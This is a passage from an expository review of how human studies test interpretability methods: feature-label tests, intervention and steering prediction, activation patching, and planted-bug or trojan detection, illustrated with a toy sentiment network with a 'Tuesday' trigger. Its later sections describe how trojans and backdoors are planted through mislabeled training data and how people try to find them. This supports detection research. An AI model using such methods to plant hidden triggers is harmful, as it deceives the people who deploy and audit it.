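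Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They averaged 65 percent accuracy, scoring above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Their result can be compared with the two-choice task using normalized gain, which is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. The normalized gain is 56 percent for the odd-one-out test and 60 percent for an accuracy of 80 percent in the two-choice task. These figures are closer together than the raw accuracies, although the tests used very different material.

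Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the "gold standard" and accept language models as judges only if their scores correlate strongly with people's. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively, even without being able to put it into words, and so tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. A language model would overrate a feature's interpretability, by this definition, if it recognized a pattern too convoluted for people. This did not seem to happen in their experiment, where the model Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly scored lower than the human participants. Its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

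This is a good reason to check automatic scores against people, but the human scores need checking too. The participants had designed the test, and they saw several trials for each feature, so they could learn from earlier ones. They shuffled the trials to reduce this effect. A participant might also identify the intruder because its randomly highlighted words have nothing in common with each other, without working out what the other four texts share.

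### Features that miss similar inputs

Looking at texts that activate a feature doesn't show a reader which texts fail to activate it. If the texts are all harmful requests, the reader will probably assume that the feature detects harmful requests in general. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests this assumption. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature activates on texts similar to those known to activate it.

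Researchers studied a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. For each feature they tested, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate the feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

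Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts failed to activate the features because they weren't similar enough to the activating examples. They had people rate texts without knowing where the texts came from. The raters found 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to be caused by the features rather than by differences in the new texts.

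Only about 6 percent of the clear-looking features missed half or more of the new texts. The true share may be higher because Tian and colleagues excluded features that activate rarely or need a long passage of context, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. They also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get larger, partly because specialized features replace broad ones.

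A person who reads the label "mathematics" might reasonably expect the feature to respond to algebra, given everything they saw, but they will be wrong if a separate algebra feature activates instead. This kind of error also matters for safety, because someone who monitors a feature for harmful requests would miss every request that fails to activate it.

### Extreme activations and easy distractors

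Borowski and colleagues used photographs from the two ends of the ranking because they wanted to know how well people could do at best. They warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images. In the mail filter, for example, the viewer who took neuron 1 for a link detector will correctly choose a message with thirty links over an empty one. But given a message with two links and one with four attachments, the viewer will wrongly choose the one with links. Its activation is 2, while the four attachments add 0.6 each, for an activation of 2.4.

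In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks with less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph still activated the component more than about 99 percent of all photographs did, but accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. Components that were easy in the original test were not always easy in this one. They also checked whether moderate activations might reflect a different kind of behavior, which would have made the harder test unfair. The activations they plotted tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak to suggest this.

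Results were less striking in the odd-one-out test, where Paulo and Belrose averaged 78 percent on the strongest activations and did worse on weaker ones, but stayed well above chance. However, their four activating texts always came from the same activation range. Participants in the harder image test had to apply what they had learned from extreme examples to ordinary ones, which is closer to what a user of the tool has to do.

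The choice of wrong answers matters as much. Suppose the experimenters test the label "positive reviews" on small sets of reviews instead of all 1,000:

| Reviews that activate the unit | Reviews that do not | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positive ones with "Tuesday" | 10 negative ones without it | 100% | 100% |
| 10 positive ones with "Tuesday" | 10 positive ones without it | 50% | 100% |
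| All 20 with "Tuesday" | 10 positive and 10 negative ones without it | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, a false label gets a perfect score because every distractor differs in both sentiment and the trigger word. A near miss, such as a positive review that mentions Thursday, would show that the label is false. Near misses are particularly important for sparse autoencoders, since Ronge and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish features with similar themes. A test that uses unrelated texts as distractors would give two such features the same good score.

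### From parts to the whole

A person who knows exactly when the trigger unit responds may still not know what it does. The label "the trigger word" describes the inputs that activate the unit, but not its effect on the output or how many other units do the same job. In other work by the group that developed the two-choice task, people predicted how covering part of an image changes an activation, but this also concerns one component at a time.

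Small errors also accumulate. If a behavior depends on 20 components and a person has a 95 percent chance of understanding each one correctly, independently of the others, the chance that they understand all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

One way to test a whole set of labels is to replace the network's real activations with those a reader predicts from the labels and see whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. Evidently, although the labels scored well for single features, the activations predicted from them could not replace the real ones.

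Success would not have shown that the labels were accurate either. If predictions from the label "positive reviews" replaced the unit's real responses in the example network, 990 of the 1,000 outputs would stay the same, although the label's precision is 2 percent. The unit would respond to all 500 positive reviews, but their outputs would be positive anyway. The only outputs to change would be those for the ten complaints that mention Tuesday, which would become negative because the unit would no longer respond to them.

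### How to game the score

A tool builder can get better results by choosing which components to show. A builder who presented only the best third of Paulo and Belrose's features could truthfully report an accuracy above 80 percent, compared with 65 percent for all of them. The picture-matching program makes this selection cheap because it can find the easiest components before anyone pays a participant. Ronge and colleagues, who repeated some of Anthropic's work on an openly available model, conclude that sparse autoencoders produce compelling demonstrations in selected cases but are often not systematically reliable.

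Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between channels picked for their clarity and channels picked at random. This is weak evidence that selection is harmless, because the comparison used only ten participants and nine hand-picked channels, and accuracy was already so high that the hand-picked channels had little room to do better. Experimenters can avoid selection bias by drawing components at random before looking at any of them. They should also report how many components they excluded, the average score, and how widely the scores vary.

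Builders can also tune labels to the test. If the label writer sees only the strongest activations and the test uses more of the same, a label that describes just those texts will score well, as "positive reviews" did in the first row of the table above. A very broad label can also score well if only recall is reported. "Restaurant reviews" has a recall of 100 percent for the trigger unit, but a precision of 2 percent. Labels can be too broad without any intent to deceive. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the instructions for generating similar texts, the texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

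Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope developers will eventually train networks to score well on their automatic measure. The network they followed through training had its highest score after one pass through the data, when it was still a poor classifier. They suspect it had learned simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, which more complex ones later replaced. Training a network to raise the score could therefore favor simple components over the ones it needs to classify images well.

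## Predicting the effect of an intervention

To find out whether people understand what a component does, experimenters can describe an intervention, ask people to predict its effect, and then carry it out. The predictions are meant to test causal understanding, which is knowing what makes something happen and not just what tends to accompany it.

### The argument for using interventions

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, base an experiment on this idea. They wanted to know whether synthetic images show people what causes a channel to respond. Their argument has three premises:

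1. Whoever understands what causes an activation knows how it would change if the causes changed.
2. Whoever knows this can predict the effect of an intervention on those causes.
3. Synthetic images give people this understanding.

Therefore, people who have seen the synthetic images can predict the effects of interventions.

Premise 1 is close to a definition and resembles Woodward's account of explanation. It is also why predictions about ordinary photographs are not enough. Dogs' eyes and faces nearly always appear together, like the white teeth and the smile in the earlier example. Only a person's prediction of what happens when the eyes are covered would show which of the two they think the channel responds to.

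Premise 2 is less certain. A person may know that a channel responds to both eyes and ears without knowing which matters more, and so be unable to say whether covering the eyes or the ears would lower the activation more. If people fail to predict the effects, premise 2 may therefore be false instead of premise 3. Correct predictions would not establish premise 3 either, so the experiment needs a baseline.

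### Prediction and control

Three tasks involving interventions are easy to confuse:

| Task | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how a change to the input alters a component | Will the trigger unit's activation fall if somebody deletes "Tuesday"? | Knowing what the unit responds to |
| Predicting how a change to a component alters the output | Will the verdict on a complaint about a Tuesday dinner change if somebody ablates the unit? | Knowing what the unit adds to the score, and what else affects the score |
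| Controlling the output | Make the network call that complaint negative | Possibly only patience |

Control requires the least knowledge because people can achieve it by trial and error. The operator in the earlier example, who tried switches until the verdict changed, controlled the output without being able to predict what any switch would do. Conversely, an engineer may know exactly what every switch does and still be unable to get the output she wants, because no switch produces it.

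### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can predict how a change to the input affects a component's activation. In each trial, participants studied nine images that strongly activate one channel of GoogLeNet. They then saw another strongly activating photograph and two copies of it, each partly covered by a square with sides 40 percent as long as the photograph's. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

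The study involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, the paper's first authors. The main results come from five groups of 50 workers. Each group saw a different kind of example, or none, and each worker did 18 scored trials, each on a different channel. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how often simple rules that ignore the network would be right.

| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
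| No example images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the less varied area | 63% |

The abstract gives 68 percent for synthetic images, but the results section gives 67, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either way, all four groups with examples did slightly but significantly better than the group without. Synthetic images were no better than the alternatives, though with margins of error of 3 to 5 points, the study could have missed a small advantage for them.

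The simple rules make even the small benefit hard to interpret. To apply the main-object rule, three of the researchers judged which copy hid less of the most prominent object, with coin flips replacing unclear answers. The rule scored 63 percent using each researcher's judgments separately, but about 70 percent using the majority's choice. Someone who knows nothing about the channel can therefore do as well as a typical participant who has studied examples, by always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object.

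Inattention does not explain the low scores. Workers had to pass several checks, they took longer when they had examples to look at, and the two experts were only 1 to 6 points more accurate. One channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy, but accuracy on most channels was close to chance or just above it.

The channels came from Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, in which participants who were shown example images chose between two different photographs and were right 82 to 92 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the experiments had different participants and two copies of one photograph may differ less in activation than two photographs from opposite ends of the ranking. But it suggests people can recognize the kind of picture a channel responds to without knowing which part of the picture matters.

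The squares also limit what the experiment can show. Each one covers 16 percent of the photograph, which is too large to cover only the eye in a small face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely a square can cover the important part. Other researchers have since adopted the task, and *VITAL* (2025) uses it to compare newer methods of generating images.

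### From activations to effects

The effect of changing a component can be impossible to predict from observation alone. Suppose two units, A and B, have the same activation as each other on every ordinary input. Three networks could use them differently:

| Network's output | Output when A = B = 4 | Output after ablating A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| (A + B) / 2 | 4 | 2 |

A participant could study any number of ordinary inputs, with all their activations and outputs, and still be unable to tell which network this is, so they would have no basis for predicting the effect of ablating A.

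Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Let F(x) be the output for activations x, and let x₁ be the activations on one observed input. They construct a second function,

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where ζ is a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. The added term is zero for every observed input, so F and F′ fit the observations equally well. But if an intervention adds Δ to the activations, its effect under F′ differs from its effect under F by ζ · Δ, which can be any number unless Δ is also at right angles to ζ.

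For units A and B, all observed differences lie along (1, 1), so ζ can be (½, −½). Adding the resulting term, (A − B) / 2, to (A + B) / 2 gives A. If A is ablated when both units are at 4, then Δ = (−4, 0) and ζ · Δ = −2, so the effect of the ablation changes from −2 to −4, as in the table.

The problem also occurs in real language models. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked the model's features by how closely their activations were related to the output. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

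Their systematic comparison covers four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders. One method predicted the effect of an ablation with a probe, a regression that relates a feature's activation to the output across ordinary prompts. Another used the gradient, calculated with respect to the activations instead of the input. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe. The probe scored below chance partly because it read features only at the last word of the prompt. Many features were never active there, so the probe predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

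No people took part, but a person who reads a feature's activating examples has the same kind of evidence as the probe, and may be no better at predicting the effects of ablations.

### Removing the trigger unit

In the example network, ablating the trigger unit changes 10 of the 1,000 outputs, those for complaints that mention Tuesday. Four people with different beliefs about the unit predict, for each review, whether the output will change:

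| Belief about the unit | Outputs expected to change | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the 20 with "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| It detects "Tuesday" and overrides negative sentiment | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| It detects "Tuesday" and is the only reason those reviews come out positive | 20 | 99% | 50% |
| It is responsible for every positive output | 510 | 50% | 50% |

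A person who thinks the unit does nothing scores 99 percent on the full set. So does a person who knows the trigger word but forgets that ten of the reviews would be positive anyway. As in forward simulation, the result depends heavily on the test items.

Now suppose the network has a backup unit that also responds to "Tuesday" and adds the same large amount to the score. Ablating the original unit no longer changes any output, although the unit still raises the score and the label "the trigger word" is still correct. A participant who relies on the label and predicts that ten outputs will change is wrong about all ten, while a participant who wrongly believes the unit does nothing gets a perfect score.

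*Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to studies of brain damage. If damage to a region impairs a behavior, researchers assume that the region helps produce it. The backup unit shows that if the behavior survives, they cannot assume that the region plays no part in it.

The backup might also respond to "Tuesday" only when the original unit is ablated, and stay at zero otherwise. This would be harder to discover, because the backup would be at zero in every recording of the intact network's activations on ordinary reviews. A participant could know everything that happens in the intact network and still mispredict the effect of the ablation.

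Ablating both units changes the ten outputs in either case, so an experimenter can test whether a participant knows about the backup by asking about each unit alone and then both together. This works only if the experimenter knows which units to combine. A network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and a behavior may have more than one backup.

### Intervention success rate

Researchers have mostly tested steering by whether it controls the output. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, propose a measure called the intervention success rate. They increase a feature that is supposed to stand for a concept and check how often the concept appears in the model's text:

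intervention success rate = steered outputs that show the concept / all steered outputs

The experiment used ten topics, such as coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco, and 210 openings that could lead to any of them, such as "Check out this haiku I wrote:". A steered output counted as a success if it contained the topic word or phrase. To compare methods at the same strength, the researchers defined strength as the size of the change to the activations divided by the size of the original activations. For example, the mail filter's activations (3, 4) have length 5, and ablating neuron 1 changes them by 3, so the strength is 3/5 = 0.6.

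Bhalla and colleagues tested four language models and found that success rose with the strength of the intervention, then leveled off. The logit lens and the tuned lens generally worked best. Both methods translate a layer's activations into the words the model is likely to write next. They succeeded about 50 and 60 percent of the time while keeping the text almost as coherent as usual. Sparse autoencoders needed larger changes, which the researchers attribute mainly to inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labeled "references to coffee" sometimes also stood for beans, so increasing it did not reliably produce the word "coffee".

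The success rate measures whether a label correctly implies the effect of steering. This is related to whether a person can predict the effect, but the two can differ. Someone who knows that the coffee feature stands for beans may correctly predict that steering will produce text about beans, even though the attempt to produce "coffee" fails. Asking the models to talk about a topic, which requires no knowledge of internals, gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the internal methods. Bhalla and colleagues also cite a "predict/control discrepancy", meaning that the features that best predict a behavior are often not the ones that best steer it.

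### People at the controls

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave steering controls to eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. The participants thought aloud for about 40 minutes while investigating CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image caused CLIP to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's answer towards a lower-status job.

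Participants first saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and a list of features ranked by their apparent influence on it, with example images. They then received a slider for each feature. A setting of −1 removed the feature, 0 left it unchanged, and 1 doubled its activation.

| Outcome | Text on the image | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
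| Corrected the output | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

One participant corrected the output in four attempts without recognizing that the text was the problem or identifying the feature responsible. Only one of the eight understood how the slider worked. Others thought, for example, that it adjusted the model's weights or retrained the model. The interface also made control easier by ranking the features that contributed to the wrong answer, so a participant could simply turn down those near the top.

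Six participants stated a hypothesis before moving a slider. One said that a concept should be less important and "then it should jump to CEO", which it did. This is a prediction about the effect of an intervention, but Labarta and colleagues did not ask every participant for predictions or score the ones they heard. They studied how people reasoned, what they trusted and which strategies they used. After steering, six participants said they based their trust on how the model had responded. The model's response is better evidence than a plausible-looking explanation, but a person who sees it after moving a slider may not have been able to predict it.

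A larger pair of studies also let people change internal values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used networks that first estimate named concepts, such as whether a skin lesion is scaly, and then compute an answer from those estimates. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with help from one network, and 104 laypeople played blackjack with help from others. Some participants could change the estimates and immediately see the network's new answer, but nobody had to predict it.

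Experts who made such changes diagnosed 78.6 percent of the images correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none. Furby and colleagues found no significant benefit for the blackjack players either. Participants could still have come to understand the network better without improving at diagnosis or blackjack.

The study also shows why a prediction test would need carefully chosen items. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the network's answer, and only 29 of the blackjack players' 243 changes did. Someone who always predicted "no change" would have been right about 85 percent of the time for the skin network and 88 percent for the blackjack networks.

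A limited search found no study that scored people's predictions of how ablating or steering a component would change a network's output. Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier human evaluations of steering, neither of which tested prediction. In one, 12 people assessed a tool for exploring features, and in the other, 190 people rated how much emotion they perceived in steered texts.

This experiment would be easy to set up for the example network. Participants could see a complaint, the network's verdict and a circuit diagram, then predict what the verdict would be if the experimenter ablated a named unit. A comparison group would answer without the diagram.

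### Language models that predict patching results

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the results of activation patching, an intervention that replaces an activation with the one from a different input. For example, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The experimenters then run it on "Rome is the capital of", copy an activation from that run into the run on the Paris sentence, and see whether the answer changes to "Italy".

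The predicting model, or explainer, receives the Paris sentence, the copied activation, and the word position and layers where the activation will be inserted. It has to predict whether the answer will change and, if so, what the new answer will be. Li and colleagues included equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers for each position and group of layers, so an explainer could not predict whether the answer would change from the position and layers alone.

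All explainers made predictions about Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion learned numbers. A prediction is an exact match if both of its parts are right.

| Explainer | Exact match | Correct content of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 54.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 18.8% |

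Li and colleagues interpret the trained Qwen model's ten-point advantage over Llama as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. A more modest explanation is that the copied activation comes from Qwen, so it may be easier for another copy of Qwen to read. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found in a related task that explainers did better when their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining.

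A correct prediction may also reveal little about the mechanism. The activation copied from the Rome sentence may already contain information about Italy, so an explainer that can read the activation could name the new answer without representing how Qwen would compute it. Reading the activation accounts less well for correct predictions of whether the patch changes the answer, because the explainer would still have to work that out. The experiment therefore shows that patching results can be predicted from the information provided, but not that a person reading the predictions would understand why they are correct.

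### Interventions that mislead

Setting an activation to zero may put a network into a state it never normally reaches. For instance, if a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, zero does not represent the absence of what the unit detects. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that such ablations often give noisy results for this reason. A common alternative is to replace the activation with its average over many inputs.

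The kind of ablation can determine the right answer to a test item. In the mail filter, setting neuron 1 to zero changed the verdict on the message with five attachments to "not spam". If the neuron's average is 2.8, setting it to that value instead gives a score of 2 × 2.8 − 4 − 1 = 0.6, and the filter still marks the message as spam. Even a participant who understands the filter perfectly cannot predict the verdict without knowing which kind of ablation the experimenter means.

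The strength of steering matters for the same reason. Suppose a complaint has a sentiment score of −4. Steering that adds 3 leaves the verdict negative, while steering that adds 5 makes it positive. In language models, the effect changes less regularly with strength. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps very accurately, but when they steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the predictions were off by more than half the size of the actual effect for most features. A person who has learned what gentle steering does may therefore be wrong about strong steering. Very strong steering can also make a model repeat the same words over and over, as Bhalla and colleagues found. With the lens methods, the repeated word could be "yoga", which still counted as a success for the yoga feature.

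Patching can even make an unused part of a network look important. Suppose the example network has two more units, P and Q. P is 1 when a review mentions Tuesday and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the network uses it. Q would make the output positive if it were active, but it is 0 for every review. Without patching, neither unit affects any output.

An experimenter suspects that the direction (1, 1), an equal mixture of P and Q, carries information about Tuesday. She takes a complaint that does not mention Tuesday, where the units are at (0, 0), and patches in the part of the activations along this direction from a review that does mention it, where they are at (1, 0). That part is (0.5, 0.5), so Q becomes active and the output changes to positive:

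| | P | Q | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint without "Tuesday" | 0 | 0 | none |
| Review with "Tuesday" | 1 | 0 | none |
| Complaint after patching | 0.5 | 0.5 | becomes positive |

The experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to detect Tuesday. The direction carries the information through P, and changing it alters the output through Q, but these two facts are unrelated when the network runs normally. A participant who correctly believes that neither unit contributes to the network's normal output would predict that the change has no effect, and would lose a point.

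*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists three conditions that an activation pattern must meet to represent something, according to mainstream philosophical theories. It must carry information about the thing, influence behavior in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the thing. The mixture of P and Q carries information and can influence the output, so an experimenter who checked only these two things could mistake it for a representation that the network uses. She would also have to check that the information reaches the output by a route that is active without her intervention.

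### Picking large, obvious effects

Experimenters can make almost any explanation look useful by choosing interventions with large effects. Zimmermann and colleagues placed their squares where they would produce the greatest possible difference in activation, to find out how well people could do at best. Even so, the difference varied widely between photographs, and accuracy tended to be higher where it was larger. A tool builder who reported only the photographs with the largest differences would get a better score from the same images and participants.

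Bhalla and colleagues likewise describe their ten topics as an easy test that gives a kind of upper bound. When they tried religious speech, gendered language and French, no method based on the models' internals worked consistently across models and concepts. In Labarta and colleagues' study, the cause of each error was visible in the image, and every participant corrected every error. The study therefore could not show how much the tool helps with difficult cases. One participant asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out" without the tool.

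A person can also predict obvious effects correctly while misunderstanding the trigger unit. For example, they might expect ablating the unit to change the verdict on every review that mentions Tuesday. They will score 100 percent if the experimenter tests only complaints, half of which mention Tuesday. Adding favorable reviews that mention Tuesday exposes the mistake, because their verdicts stay positive after the ablation.

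An experimenter can draw components at random, sort the interventions by the size of their effect, and test people on a fixed number from each group, reporting accuracy separately for each. Without this sorting, most of the randomly drawn interventions may do nothing, and participants can then succeed by always predicting "no change". The group with no effect should include components that are active on the test input, such as a trigger unit with a backup, so that participants cannot rely on assuming that every active component changes the output.

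## Locating a planted bug

In a planted-bug test, experimenters deliberately put a fault into a network, give participants a tool for examining the network, and ask what is wrong. Participants must work out for themselves which part of the network's behavior needs attention. Because the experimenters made the fault, they know the right answer, which they would not know if the network had gone wrong by itself.

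Many planted bugs are trojans, also called backdoors. A trojan ties a specific feature of the input, the trigger, to an output that the experimenters chose. In the example network, the trigger is "Tuesday". Experimenters usually plant a trojan by adding wrongly labeled examples to the training data.

### Four grades of success

"Finding the bug" can mean four different achievements, and each needs its own evidence:

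| Grade | What the participant does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Says that the network is faulty | The participant says this more often about faulty networks than about fault-free ones |
| Naming | Says what sets off the fault | The description predicts the errors on new inputs and excludes near misses, such as "Thursday" |
| Locating | Points to the components responsible | Changing these components removes the fault, and changing others does not |
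| Repairing | Removes the fault without other damage | The errors disappear and all other outputs stay the same |

A restaurant owner who sees the example network label a complaint about cold soup as positive has noticed that the network is faulty, but she may blame the word "soup". An analyst who collects all ten misclassified complaints and sees that each mentions Tuesday can name the fault. He does not know which unit causes it, because he has not looked inside the network.

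An engineer may locate the unit but still fail to repair the network. Suppose the trigger unit also responded to "delicious", and the network could not recognize 15 of the positive reviews without it. Ablating the unit would correct the ten complaints but cause the network to misclassify those 15 reviews as negative, so accuracy would fall from 99 to 98.5 percent.

People can also reach a later grade without the earlier ones. The operator who tried switches until the verdict changed did not notice the word "Tuesday" but still located the unit. Someone can also repair the outputs without locating anything, by deleting weekdays from every review before it goes into the network. Experimenters therefore have to score each grade separately.

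### Whether people notice a fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had 54 people play quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the breed that a network predicted for each, and a heatmap. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale, and gave a reason. The heatmaps came from three methods based on the gradient. These are the median ratings for three of the networks:

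| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from partly wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network with wrong labels. They also rejected one whose top layer had lost its learned weights and one that had to classify breeds that were not in its training data. They relied mainly on the predictions in all three cases. A wrong breed next to a photograph is reason enough to reject a network, so the heatmaps may have contributed nothing. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about.

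Participants were more divided about the network that relied on backgrounds. Most said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the network. The heatmaps probably did show the fault, because when the researchers trained another network to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds, its heatmaps highlighted the backgrounds. Some participants apparently noticed the unexpected highlighting without concluding that the network was faulty.

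In a later experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, varied what participants knew in advance. They told some of their 200 participants which misleading signals a network might rely on, and told the others nothing. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The experiment compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only predictions. Apart from SmoothGrad heatmaps, the explanations were concept scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on a concept that somebody has named, and a ranking of training images by their influence on the output. Participants used the same 5-point scale:

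| Explanation | Not told, fault-free network | Not told, faulty network | Told, fault-free network | Told, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When participants did not know what to look for, all three explanations made them significantly more doubtful about the faulty network than predictions alone did, but none lowered its median rating below the middle of the scale. Participants who saw ranked training images were just as doubtful about the fault-free network, so this explanation may only have made them more cautious.

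Among participants who knew the possible faults, only concept scores led to a rejection. However, somebody has to name a concept before the method can score it. A person who already suspects that "Tuesday" is a trigger could use concept scores to confirm it, but few people would think to ask about weekdays.

A more recent experiment, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), tested whether people notice a fault that could occur in practice, discrimination by race or gender. Participants judged a model's decisions about bar exam candidates. Some saw only basic information about the model with each decision, while others also saw statistics about its accuracy. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the model and checked their written comments for signs that they had noticed the discrimination. Reading comments tests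 whether people notice a fault without first suggesting that there is one.

### Naming the trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. There were four of each type:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers work |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji makes the output "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
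| Style: a texture applied to the whole photograph | An elephant-skin texture makes the output "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature: an object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork makes the output "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers tested nine methods that generate or select pictures likely to produce a given output. These methods don't need photographs that contain the trigger. For example, if a fork makes the network answer "cicada", the pictures for "cicada" may contain prongs. The study had 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

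The best result was 49 percent. No method helped people recognize the style triggers in general. Pictures for individual neurons inside the network were less useful than pictures for the output, even though the researchers picked the ten neurons that contributed most to the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures for single neurons often show things unrelated to the trigger.

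The multiple-choice format inflates the 49 percent score, because random guessing among eight options is right 12.5 percent of the time. Correcting for this gives (0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or about 42 percent. Even this may overstate how often people recognized the trigger, because they can guess better than randomly. A participant who sees a vague metallic shape may rule out six of the eight options and guess between "fork" and "spoon", which gives a 50 percent chance of being right without being able to name the trigger.

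A control group that gets no explanations could show whether some options are more tempting than others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) had such a group. It randomly assigned 70 people to look for the causes of an AI agent's mistakes in a game either with explanations (37 people) or without them (33 people).

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that followed from the trojan study. In one challenge, entrants had to produce pictures or captions that helped people score above 49 percent on the original questions, and one team set a new record. In the other, entrants had to name four secret triggers themselves, without a list of options. They knew only the network and the output that each trigger produced.

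| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | yes | no ("barrel") | no ("white dog") | no ("boxing gloves") |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | yes | yes | yes | no ("Christmas tree") |
| Nicolson | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Moore and colleagues | yes | no ("basket") | yes | yes |
| Yun and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entrants named the right trigger in 15 of 20 attempts. Guessing cannot plausibly explain this, since the trigger could have been almost any object. But the entrants were specialists using their own methods, so the result does not show how well others would do with the same tools. None of the secret triggers was a style, the type that every method in the original study had failed on.

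### Recovering a hidden rule

Participants can name a trigger without learning anything about a network's components, so Stephen Casper set two challenges that also required explaining the mechanism. For each, he made up a secret rule for labeling data, trained a small network on the labels, and asked others to recover the rule and explain how the network applied it. Casper chose the problems for the participants, whereas researchers often demonstrate their methods on problems they picked themselves.

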